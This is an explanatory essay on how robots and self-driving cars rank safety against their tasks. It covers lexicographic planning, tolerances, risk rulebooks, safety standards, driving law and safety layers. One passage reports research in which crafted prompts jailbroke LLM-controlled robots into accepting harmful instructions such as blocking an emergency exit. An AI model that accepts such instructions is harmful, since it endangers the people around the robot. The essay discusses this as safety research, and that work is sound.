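In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reject premise 5. They argue that absolute rules protect individuals, so the risks to different people should not be added together. On this view, shooting both skiers is permissible if the evidence against each one is strong enough. For the courier, this suggests a limit on the risk to each person. If the same night nurse is always behind the door, a year of slow passes gives that nurse a 31% chance of being struck. Spread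 evenly over 1,000 members of staff, the same passes give each person a chance of about 1 in 2,700. Unlike limits per delivery or per fleet, a limit per person distinguishes these cases. But it could also allow 365 strikes a year across a thousand hospitals, as long as no individual's risk was too high. A regulator responsible for the total would also want a fleet limit.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use ordinary expected utility theory to defend absolute priorities. No number of mild headaches can outweigh a life if their combined importance approaches a limit lower than the importance of a life. Preventing a single headache can still outweigh a tiny chance of death. In this kind of theory, each extra small benefit matters less than the one before, so acts that are worthwhile individually may not be worthwhile together.

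For the courier, suppose that all the time it could ever save is worth at most half as much as avoiding one strike, and that the value of saved time levels off as

0.5 × (1 − e<sup>−S/50,000</sup>)

where *S* is the total number of seconds saved. The first 15 seconds are worth 15 in 100,000 of a strike, so they justify the extra 9 in 100,000 risk of passing at full speed. After about 1,700 such deliveries, another 15 seconds is no longer worth the risk. This explains why the permission runs out, and it does so without a contradiction. But the right speed at today's doorway now depends on how much time the courier has saved in the past, and perhaps on how much every other courier has saved too.

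A fleet operator can avoid some of this bookkeeping by giving every robot the same penalty for harm, set so that the expected yearly total stays within the fleet's limit. No robot then has to track what the others have done, or stop in December because the fleet has used up its limit. The operator would still need a separate limit for each person, because the shared penalty alone could leave the night nurse with the whole 31%.

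## Ranking safety strictly above the task

A price on harm lets enough saved time outweigh an injury, and a limit ignores every risk below it. A designer who dislikes both can put the aims in a strict order instead, so that delivery time counts only between options that are equally safe. Option A then beats option B if A does better on the highest-ranked aim on which they differ. For costs c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on, with c<sub>1</sub> ranked highest, that means there is some *i* for which

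c<sub>i</sub>(A) < c<sub>i</sub>(B), and c<sub>j</sub>(A) = c<sub>j</sub>(B) for every j < i

Dictionaries order words the same way, which is why mathematicians call this lexicographic order. The second letter matters only if the first letters match.

A planner can find the best option by going down the list:

1. Find the lowest value that the first cost can take.
2. Discard every option that doesn't reach it.
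3. Find the lowest second cost among the options that remain, discard the rest, and carry on down the ranking.
4. Stop when only one option is left or there are no more costs.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that optimising for ranked aims one at a time takes a lot of computation, because each aim needs its own optimisation and each optimisation has one more constraint than the last.

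Strict ranking can still be fast enough for a real robot. In *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (Du, Zhou and Schoellig, 2026), a robot arm on a wheeled base has to visit three people in turn. The controller ranks the current task above the next one. While the hand is serving one person, the base may start moving towards the next, but only in ways that don't disturb the hand's task. The robot finished a sequence of deliveries 2.3 times faster than with a typical controller that handled one task at a time.

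Strict order suits this robot because its nine degrees of freedom let it hold its hand in the same place in many ways, so many options satisfy the first aim and the second can be used to choose among them. Du and colleagues also kept collisions out of the ranking and instead required a minimum distance from obstacles, which works when the robot knows where the obstacles are. When the first aim is to minimize the probability of hitting someone hidden, usually only one option has the lowest probability, so the second aim has no effect on the choice.

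### Why the courier stays parked

Suppose the courier's first cost is the probability of a strike and its second is delivery time. Parking has a probability of zero and every other option has more, so the planner discards all the others at step 2 and never looks at delivery time. The general argument runs:

1. No gain in the task may buy any added probability of harm.
2. Nearly every action adds some probability of harm.
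3. Staying still adds the least.
4. So the robot should stay still.

If safety ranks strictly above the task, no gain can justify any added probability of injury. As in Huemer's argument, someone can refuse to injure people to save time and still accept a tiny chance of injuring them. About 9,999 of 10,000 passes at full speed end with a quick delivery and nobody hurt, which is the best possible result if the ranking applies to what actually happens. The problem arises when the planner has to rank probabilities beforehand. A defender of the strict ranking could reply that the robot must decide beforehand, and that the person behind the door gains nothing from a faster delivery. This seems to justify giving that person's safety a lot of weight, but not cancelling every delivery in the building.

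Ranking safety strictly above the task requires more precise risk estimates than the planner has. The choice of prior alone can change the estimated probability of a rare strike by a factor of two. Yet a planner that follows a strict ranking would choose a route with an estimated strike probability of 1.00 in a million over one with 1.01 in a million, however much longer the first route took.

Nearly every action adds some risk, but the planner's model doesn't always include it, and a strict ranking is very sensitive to whether it does. Suppose a courier robot believes there is a 1% chance that a person is present, and its planner represents that belief with 100 random samples, called particles. In 37% of cases, none of the particles includes the person. The planner then calculates zero probability of harm at full speed, the same as for parking, and the robot drives past at full speed because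 delivery time breaks the tie. In the other 63% of cases it parks, although the real danger is the same.

The premise that staying still adds the least risk can fail, since a stopped car may be hit from behind and somebody may trip over a parked courier robot. Suppose the chance of a tripping injury is 1 in 10 million for each minute that the courier stands in the corridor. After ten minutes, parking is as dangerous as the detour. A planner that looked far enough ahead would therefore take the detour straight away. But a planner that looked only one minute ahead would park again every minute, because each extra minute is safer than setting off. Over an eight-hour shift, the chance of an injury would be about 1 in 21,000, nearly five times that of one slow pass.

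The patient waiting for the delivery can also come to harm. Suppose the courier is carrying an urgent drug, and each second of delay adds a 1 in 10 million chance of an injury as serious as a strike. Counting both kinds of harm, in chances per million:

| Option | Strike | Delay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at full speed | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Pass slowly | 10 | 7.5 | **17.5** |
| Take the detour | 1 | 18 | 19 |

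Parking would be far worse, since the drug would never arrive. The slow pass is now the safest option, so a strict order picks it without any tolerance. The designer still has to weigh speed against strikes, though, because the harm assigned to each second of delay determines how much risk of a strike the robot accepts to save time. Counting delay as harm also only helps when delay is dangerous, so a courier carrying clean sheets would have no such reason to move.

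The argument shows that a robot that ranks safety strictly above its task will do whatever is least dangerous according to its model, regardless of the effect on the task. For most errands, though not necessarily all, that means staying where it is.

### Tolerances and thresholds

The usual fix is to ignore small differences in the first aim. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, point out that robots which plan by sampling possible motions hardly ever find two with exactly the same cost. Without a tolerance, the first aim alone would determine almost every choice. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict ranking selects the first plan because its first cost is 0.001 lower, despite its much higher second cost.

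A designer can measure the tolerance from the best available option or from zero. With a tolerance ε, the planner keeps every option for which

c<sub>1</sub> ≤ (lowest available c<sub>1</sub>) + ε

and then picks the one with the lowest second cost. With a fixed threshold, it counts only the part of the risk above the threshold. If either is set at 1 in 100,000, the courier keeps parking, the detour and the slow pass. The slow pass is the fastest of these, so the courier goes slowly.

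The two rules agree as long as parking is available and counts as zero. Without parking, they can differ. Suppose there are three routes:

| Route | Probability of a strike | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 in 100,000 | 180 s |
| B | 0.8 in 100,000 | 120 s |
| C | 1.5 in 100,000 | 75 s |

With a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 measured from the best option, the planner keeps A and B and chooses B. If route A is closed, the lowest remaining probability is 0.8 in 100,000, so the planner keeps B and C and chooses C. Closing a route that the courier was not going to use therefore nearly doubles the chance of a strike. With a fixed threshold of 1 in 100,000, the planner chooses B in both cases.

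Comparing the routes two at a time is worse still, because the planner could cycle through them without settling on one. B beats A and C beats B, since the probabilities in each pair are within the tolerance and the faster route wins. But A beats C, because their probabilities differ by more than the tolerance and the safer route wins.

Both repairs give up the principle that made strict order attractive, because below the cut-off even a small time saving can now justify more risk. Suppose another route took 76 seconds and had a 1 in a million chance of a strike. The courier would still choose the slow pass, accepting ten times the danger to save one second, as if a strike were no worse than about 31 hours of delay. Just above the cut-off, it would accept any delay to avoid a slightly higher risk. A designer could soften this by using the threshold to discard dangerous options and then weighing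 risk against time to choose among the rest. If a strike counts as 1 million seconds of delay, the 76-second route scores 77 and the slow pass 85, so the courier takes the safer route.

Tiny differences in estimated risk can still change the courier's choice, but now at the edge of the tolerance. If the estimate for the slow pass rises from 1.00 to 1.01 in 100,000, the courier takes the detour and arrives 105 seconds later. The cut-off also applies to each delivery separately, so many permitted risks can add up to a large one.

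With two aims, the damage a tolerance can do is at least limited. The chosen option is at most ε worse than the best on the first aim. Razzaq and colleagues show that this reassurance disappears with three. Suppose the hospital ranks strikes first, scraped walls second and delivery time third, and the planner has two plans:

| Plan | Strikes per 100,000 | Scrapes per 1,000 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
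| First | 0 | 5 | 75 s |
| Second | 0.9 | 2 | 600 s |

A strict order with no tolerance picks the first plan because it has no strikes. With a tolerance of 1 on each of the top two aims, both plans pass the test on strikes. The planner then rejects the first plan for its scrapes, leaving the second, which is more dangerous and takes eight times as long. The planner would choose the second plan however slow it was. Razzaq and colleagues suggest keeping every plan that no other plan beats on all the aims, which preserves the right answer but slows the search.

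Halder and colleagues use steps instead of a sliding tolerance. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could fall in the same step, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. This too can reverse the exact order. In their example, a car that has to get round a broken-down vehicle ranks avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in its lane third. One path makes slightly more progress than another but breaks the lane rule more. Under the exact strict order the car takes that path, but with steps the two count as equal on progress, so it takes the other. Most drivers would probably agree with the stepped version. In 10,000 simulated problems with eight ranked rules, finer steps brought the results closer to the exact order, but they also bring back the sensitivity to small differences that steps were meant to remove.

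### A car passing pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, combines thresholds with the risk measures from earlier. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, where each rule has a number for how badly a robot broke it. The ranking can leave two rules unordered, such as protecting property and protecting animals. Earlier rulebooks could only grade a drive once it was over. To compare plans beforehand, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule *r* a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ, and replaces the rule with

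r<sub>risk</sub> = max(ρ(r) − γ, 0)

A chance constraint is a simple case, with the limit on harm as the top rule and the task below it.

The paper's example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There are four scenarios, with illustrative probabilities:

- **98%:** nobody enters the road.
- **0.1%:** someone enters whatever the car does.
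- **0.9%:** someone enters if the car slows down at all, because they think it is giving way.
- **1%:** someone enters only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed while moving 1 metre sideways. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and staying in the lane second. Keeping up with traffic and passenger comfort come below both, with no order between them. The numbers for breaking each rule are:

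| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone enters | Square of impact speed | Metres out of lane | Speed lost (m/s) | Discomfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The impact speed matters only if someone enters the road. In that case, keeping speed or slowing gently ends in a collision, while the other two manoeuvres avoid one.

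Slowing gently raises the probability of a collision from 0.1% to 1%, even though it looks cautious. It reduces the square of the impact speed, a measure of severity, by about a fifth, but the expected value of that square still rises nearly eightfold, from 0.225 to 1.75. A planner that predicted the pedestrians' movements before choosing a speed would not account for the higher probability of a collision, so it would rate slowing gently as an improvement.

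The choice of manoeuvre depends on how the designer measures the collision risk and where the threshold lies. Wongpiromsarn labels VaR and CVaR by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so a level of 0.999 there means the worst 0.1% here. If the car may not leave its lane by as much as a metre, the results include:

| Measure of collision risk | Keep speed | Slow gently | Threshold | Chosen manoeuvre |
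| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaR, worst 0.1% | 0 | 175 | 0 | Keep speed |
| VaR, worst 0.05% | 225 | 175 | 0 | Brake hard |
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | 0 | Brake hard |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 | 200 | Keep speed |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 | 200 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | 200 | Slow gently |

Braking hard and moving sideways both have zero collision risk under every measure. If the designer allows the vehicle to move a metre out of its lane, moving sideways breaks no rule, so it replaces both hard braking and gentle slowing in the table.

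The paralysis argument holds when the threshold on the expected value is zero. The car then makes an emergency stop whenever it approaches people on a pavement, although the chance of a collision at its present speed is only 1 in 1,000. If the threshold is instead on the VaR over the worst 0.1%, that chance is treated as zero and the car drives on.

Gentle slowing is the hardest choice to obtain. Under CVaR, the tail must be smaller than about 0.13% for keeping speed to score worse than slowing gently, which scores 175. The threshold must also be at least 175 and below the score for keeping speed. With a lower threshold, the car would brake hard, and with a higher one, it would keep its speed. Under a threshold of 175, hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h is not a violation. Few people would accept that as a safety rule, so the example is probably better evidence against slowing gently here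 than for any of the settings that select it.

Some of the zero risks in the example also seem too low. A car braking at 4.5 m/s² from 15 metres per second stops in exactly 25 metres, the distance to the pedestrians, so a delay of a tenth of a second would carry it 1.5 metres too far. The example gives moving sideways zero collision risk because the top rule covers only pedestrians. Yet Wongpiromsarn got the idea for the example from a crash in Romania in which a Tesla swerved to avoid someone lying in the road and hit an oncoming car.

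The method rules out circular preferences like those among the three routes. It also makes a choice easier to explain, because if a rejected manoeuvre is better under one rule, the chosen one must do better in at least one possible scenario under a rule that doesn't rank lower. But any manoeuvre that stays within all its thresholds counts as optimal. With VaR over the worst 0.1% and a metre allowed out of the lane, keeping speed ties with moving sideways, even though moving sideways would avoid the 1-in-1,000 collision.

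### Why a large weight is not a ranking

A designer can get the effect of a strict order by giving harm a very large penalty in a single score, but only if the designer knows how large the other penalties can get. The courier switches to the detour when the penalty for harm reaches about 11.7 million seconds, a threshold that depends on the detour taking 105 seconds longer than the slow pass. In a larger hospital where the detour takes 1,050 seconds longer, the penalty would have to exceed about 117 million seconds to keep safety ranked first.

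If every cost is a whole number no greater than *M*, there is a formula that always works. For *N* aims, the score is

Σ<sub>i</sub> (M + 1)<sup>N−i</sup> · c<sub>i</sub>

For example, suppose the courier's planner records the probability of a strike in whole steps and the delivery time in whole seconds up to 3,600. One step of probability then counts as 3,601 seconds, more than any possible saving of time. But if a delivery took 5,000 seconds, the planner could choose a higher probability of a strike to save time.

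Halder and colleagues avoid this by making the top step of each penalty cover everything above a certain level. In their example with the broken-down vehicle, a collision adds 32 to the score, each step of lost progress adds 4, and each step out of lane adds 1. With at most 6 steps of lost progress and 3 out of lane, these two penalties together add no more than 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. The best path scores 5 and the one with a collision scores 48.

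For costs that vary continuously, Razzaq and colleagues prove that no single score can reproduce a strict order. The standard reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose there were such a score. For any probability of a strike, a 60-second delivery must score better than a 75-second one, which leaves a gap between the two scores.
2. The gaps for different probabilities cannot overlap, because every delivery with the lower probability must score better than every delivery with the higher one.
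3. Each gap contains a fraction, so each probability would have a fraction of its own.
4. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, tested how much strict ranking matters. They used a trained model that proposes 16 paths for a delivery robot. The robot should avoid steps it cannot climb and, as a lower priority, keep off people's lawns. A long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps avoiding steps the higher priority on one delivery may fail to do so on the next.

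Their method has two parts. It first adjusts each path to reduce the lower-ranked cost *f*, without letting the higher-ranked cost *g* rise. It moves the path against the direction

d = ∇f + λ∇g, with λ = max( (φ − ∇f · ∇g) / |∇g|², 0 )

where ∇ is the direction in which a cost rises fastest and φ is how quickly *g* has to fall. If getting off the lawn doesn't conflict with this, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to meet the requirement. Suppose the quickest way off the lawn is diagonally forwards and to the right, but going forwards leads to a high kerb. With φ at zero, the formula removes the forward part of the adjustment and keeps the part to the right. This protects *g* only for small adjustments, because the directions change as the path moves.

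The planner then filters the paths. It keeps those close to the best on steps, then those close to the best on lawn, and then those that make the most progress. In 60 simulated deliveries, with each method run three times, the averages were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Distance on lawn | Failures at a high step | Distance driven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 44.3 of 60 | 9.2 m | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
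| Weighted sum, three best settings | 49.7 to 51.0 | 6.3 to 6.8 m | 5.7 to 8.3 | 27.4 to 27.7 m |
| Strict order with tolerances | 56.0 | 2.6 m | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

With the strict order, the robot did better on both aims but drove about 9 metres further per delivery. Jia and How chose routes that would provoke conflicts, with a lawn on 55 of the 60 direct lines to the goal, so the advantage would presumably be smaller in an ordinary town. Neither aim involved people, so the experiment also provides little evidence about injuries.

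When costs stayed within a similar range from one task to the next, a weighted sum with a good weight did as well as the strict order. On a set of tasks with a robot arm, the strict order succeeded 81% of the time and a tuned weighted sum 78%, a difference within the variation between runs. But a good weight was harder to find than a good setting for the strict order. In another test, where an arm had to pass a rod between six obstacles, the strict order reached 100% success with its main setting anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000. The weighted sum reached 100% only with a weight near 1, and fell to 90% with weights from 10 to 1,000 and to 45% or less with weights of 0.01 and below.

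Weighting can fail abruptly when one weight changes. In a simpler test with three ranked aims, Jia and How gave avoiding walls a weight of 30 and avoiding lawn a weight of 3, and the paths stayed clear of the walls. When they raised the lawn weight to 10, the path entered a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

Their delivery robot also needed some protection from paralysis, because a path that goes nowhere crosses no lawn and climbs no steps. The planner can remove paths that keep the robot still before it ranks the rest. Its adjustments move a path only sideways, so it cannot improve a path's ranking by backing away from the goal. A hospital could remove parking from the courier's options in the same way. The courier would then take the detour, or the slow pass if it also had a tolerance. But sometimes a robot has to stay still, as the Cruise taxi should have done with a person underneath it, so the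 designer would need to specify when parking is allowed again.

### Asimov's "Runaround"

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) seems to show a robot paralysed by a ranking of laws. The Second Law tells a robot to obey orders, and the Third Law tells it to protect itself unless that conflicts with a higher law. On Mercury, two engineers casually send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that poses some danger to robots. Speedy ends up circling the pool.

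If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would have fetched the selenium, because obedience ranks above self-protection. But his makers had strengthened the Third Law because he was so expensive, and the engineers gave the order so casually that it was weak, so the two laws act as weights. Suppose the order pulls with a strength of 4 at any distance, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 400 divided by the distance in metres. They balance 100 metres from the pool, and Speedy can neither go in nor leave. When the engineers put a dangerous acid in his path, he only moves to a new point of balance. Finally, one of them walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, overrides the other two.

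## Who or what sets the order of priorities

Speedy had a written ranking in the Three Laws, but his behaviour didn't follow it. A real robot's behaviour can also imply a different ranking from the one someone has stated for it.

A robot's priorities are hard to infer from its behaviour because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. A courier robot that passes a doorway at full speed may rank delivery time above safety, or it may have concluded that the room is empty. An observer could test this by putting a person in plain view. If the robot still doesn't slow down, a belief that the room is empty is no longer a good explanation.

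*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) is a benchmark for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 48% of its tasks, and 12.5% of those successes were unsafe. For another model, ACT, 37.5% of the successes were unsafe. Both models sometimes behaved as if finishing the task mattered more than safety, but nobody necessarily chose that order. A model that failed to notice the hazards could get the same score.

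### Law and official guidance

BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules for self-driving cars, which a commission drew up for Germany's transport ministry. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development.

Rule 7 sets a strict order of priorities. When a hazard is unavoidable, the car must allow damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. Cars may still drive under this rule, because Rule 2 allows them on the road if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and Rule 3 permits some remaining risk.

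The rules are less clear about choosing between people. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. But it also allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". A car that swerves away from three people and hits one reduces the number of injuries, but arguably offsets one victim against three. The rule adds that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it, which would protect a bystander on the pavement. Under Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

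Rule 7 also gives little guidance on probabilities. A courier robot clearly should scrape a wall rather than hit someone. But if it applied the same ranking to the mere chance of hitting someone, it would scrape the wall on 10,000 deliveries to prevent one injury.

Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results. A 2021 act then required autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, contains the detailed approval rules.

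The EU has its own approval rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024), they too forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics, and also forbid ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of its passengers. The second ban matters because only the passengers choose the car. In 2016, a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

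Anyone can read these rankings, and a legislature can change them, but it is harder to check whether a particular car follows them. The German commission's Rule 12 therefore calls for guidance on programming the cars to be made public and reviewed by an independent body.

### Safety standards

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, ranks hazards by how much effort engineers must put into preventing them. It uses three scales:

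- **Severity**, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure**, from E1 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means more than a tenth of its operating time.
- **Controllability**, from C1 to C3, for how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could.

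Engineers look up the combination in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives grade D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

A power steering fault that could turn the wheel sharply at motorway speed would be graded D, because people could die (S3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (E4), and few drivers could correct the steering (C3). If the fault were dangerous only on icy roads, which account for less than 1% of driving time (E2), the three numbers would add up to 8 and the grade would be B.

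A committee therefore chose the trade-off in the table. A fault that could kill in a fairly common situation (S3, E3, C3) gets the same grade as one that could cause severe but probably survivable injuries in a very common situation (S2, E4, C3). Removing the driver can also raise the grade. A fault that could kill in a very common situation gets a B if almost any driver could correct it, but a D if nobody is at the wheel and nobody else can avoid the harm.

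Robot makers use a similar method from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety functions of machine controls. They assess whether an injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If a courier robot could seriously injure someone and works around people all day, its emergency stop needs performance level d if people can usually get out of the way. If they can't, which is more realistic at a blind doorway, it needs level e, the highest. Level e allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation.

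ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, puts protective measures in a strict order. Designers should first remove the hazard, then guard against what remains, and only then rely on warnings. For a courier robot, they would lower the top speed before adding a sensor, and add a sensor before putting a warning sign on the door.

These rankings apply before the robot sets off. The grades determine how reliable the courier's emergency stop must be, but not whether the courier should pass the doorway slowly or take the detour. Outsiders can read the standards but seldom see how a manufacturer graded its own product.

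### Written rules and instructions for robots

When a language model chooses a robot's tasks, the designer can put the priorities in the model's prompt. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with AutoRT, a system in which a model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. Its "Robot Constitution" began with rules based on Asimov's laws. Other rules excluded tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects, and tasks that needed two arms, because each robot had only one.

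Sermanet and colleagues later had models generate such rules from examples and amend them. On their benchmark, the best generated rules matched human judgements more often than human-written rules did. Even the best rules did not bring full agreement, so a model may not apply a readable rule as people would.

Written rules are easy to correct, but users may be able to talk a model out of following them. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used specially worded prompts to make three robot systems accept harmful instructions, such as blocking an emergency exit. Such prompts could not change a speed limit set in a courier robot's motor controller.

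Designers can also rank instructions by who gives them. The hospital might set the courier robot's speed limit and let nurses mark a delivery as urgent but not raise the limit, because the nurse benefits from a faster delivery while the person behind the door bears the risk. The passenger in a robotic wheelchair has a better claim than the nurse to choose a bumpy shortcut, since the passenger bears that risk, but not to speed past a blind doorway, where someone else could be hit.

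People rarely specify how much risk is acceptable when they give a robot instructions. A nurse who asks a courier robot to hurry probably wants it to skip other errands, not to accept ten times the chance of hitting someone. The designer has to decide beforehand what a request to hurry can change.

### Rankings inferred from context

Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, let robots work out which ranking applies. The designer lists the possible contexts and gives each a strict order. These are the orders for a simulated warehouse:

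| Context | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backlogged | finish quickly | avoid congestion | avoid human zones |
| Congested | avoid congestion | finish quickly | avoid human zones |
| Human traffic | avoid human zones | avoid congestion | finish quickly |

The robots start by treating the three contexts as equally likely. To find out which is true, two robots must reach a pair of checkpoints at the same time and combine what they observe. They visit the most informative checkpoints first, and when only one context remains possible, each robot plans its path using the ranking that a person wrote for that context.

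The method identified the context within 20 steps in the warehouse, compared with 60 to 80 for two earlier methods. With 35 robots, planning how to identify the context took less than two minutes, compared with more than 40 and more than 80 minutes for the earlier methods. The path planner found the best plan under the given ranking in all 15 test problems, even with a five-second limit. Rustagi and colleagues measured speed and how well the plans followed the table, but not harm or whether the table was good.

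The first row of the table is questionable. In a backlogged warehouse, a robot would drive through a human zone to save one second. The workers there would bear the risk, although they didn't cause the backlog.

The method also assumes that an observation never rules out the true context. Suppose the courier passes the door slowly during visiting hours, and at full speed otherwise. During visiting hours, someone is behind the door 5% of the time. If the courier always recognises visiting hours, the chance of a strike on those deliveries is 5 in 100,000. If it fails to recognise them one time in ten, the average chance rises to 9.5 in 100,000.

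### Rankings inferred from people's preferences

A designer could instead ask people which behaviour they prefer and fit a ranking to their answers, as Geisslinger did for the weights in his planner. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues asked people to compare different ways for a car to get through 92 traffic scenarios. Experts had ranked 14 driving rules beforehand, and their ranking predicted the answers fairly well. Models trained on the answers could do somewhat better but were harder to understand.

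People do not agree on how a car should drive, and they may not know what they want. Basu and colleagues found in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017) that people tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They chose the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. A car that copied its owner would therefore give many owners a ride they disliked. Participants' preferences also varied with the traffic situation.

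People's priorities also depend on who bears the risk. In surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016), most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Surveys of buyers and of pedestrians could therefore produce opposite rankings.

Even if everyone answers consistently, a vote may not produce a ranking. Suppose the hospital's staff fall into three equal groups:

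| Group | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses | fast delivery | quiet | clear corridors |
| Night staff | quiet | clear corridors | fast delivery |
| Porters | clear corridors | fast delivery | quiet |

Two-thirds of the staff rank fast delivery above quiet, two-thirds rank quiet above clear corridors, and two-thirds rank clear corridors above fast delivery. These majority preferences form a cycle, so somebody has to choose how to break it. If a designer trains a model on all the answers together, the training procedure determines how the cycle is broken, and the staff may never find out how.

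### A safety layer that overrides the planner

A separate safety layer checks each action and changes it if it looks dangerous. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added one to a VLA model that controls a robot arm. A second model looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. The software then locates it with depth cameras and draws an ellipsoid round it and another round the robot's hand. If *h* is the gap between the two, the layer finds the action *u* closest to the model's choice that satisfies

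dh/dt ≥ −10h

The speed at which the gap closes, per second, can therefore be at most ten times the current gap. The hand can approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 cm away, and at up to 10 cm per second when it is 1 cm away. If the model's action already meets the condition, the layer doesn't change it.

Hu and colleagues tested this in 1,600 simulated runs:

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
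| --- | --- | --- |
| No collision, all tasks | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, all tasks | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| No collision, long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% |
| Task completed, long tasks | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Runs continued after a collision, so without the layer the arm must have completed its task despite a collision in at least 40.7% of runs. The layer improved overall success partly because it stopped the arm from knocking over objects that then hid its target.

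On long tasks, the arm collided less but also finished less often. This is probably partly because the layer can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, as Hu and colleagues observed. The model may then behave erratically and never get back to the task. However, when the arm could move but not rotate, the layer raised success on long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%.

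The layer ranks avoiding one obstacle strictly above the task and ignores the other obstacles. The hand provably cannot hit the chosen obstacle if the layer locates it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Yet 31% of runs had a collision, because the layer picked the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position or size, or because another part of the arm hit something.

The courier's planner needs to account for any such layer. Otherwise it might choose the doorway because that route is faster, then choose it again after the layer stops the robot. If the planner's model includes the stop, it can choose the detour from the start.

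A designer can read and adjust a safety layer without retraining the robot's main model. An operator can also switch the layer off. The car in the Uber crash had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but that system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving.

### Priorities learned in training

*SafeDojo* (2026) distinguishes methods that intervene while a robot is working from those that build safety into its model during training. SafeVLA is one of the training methods, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it as a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on each kind of safety cost.

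Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that such a budget limits danger only on average, and that penalising danger everywhere can make a robot too cautious. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, it rewards only getting back to safety. This resembles a strict order with a threshold, but it applies only during training, not while the robot works.

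In five simulated settings, they compared the two methods:

| Setting | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Safety cost, SafeVLA | Safety cost, ShieldVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small robot in a cluttered room | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household robot going to a place | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household robot fetching an object | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
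| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without breaking a safety rule. ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every setting, but even in its best setting it failed in about a third of runs. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in its table average about 47%.

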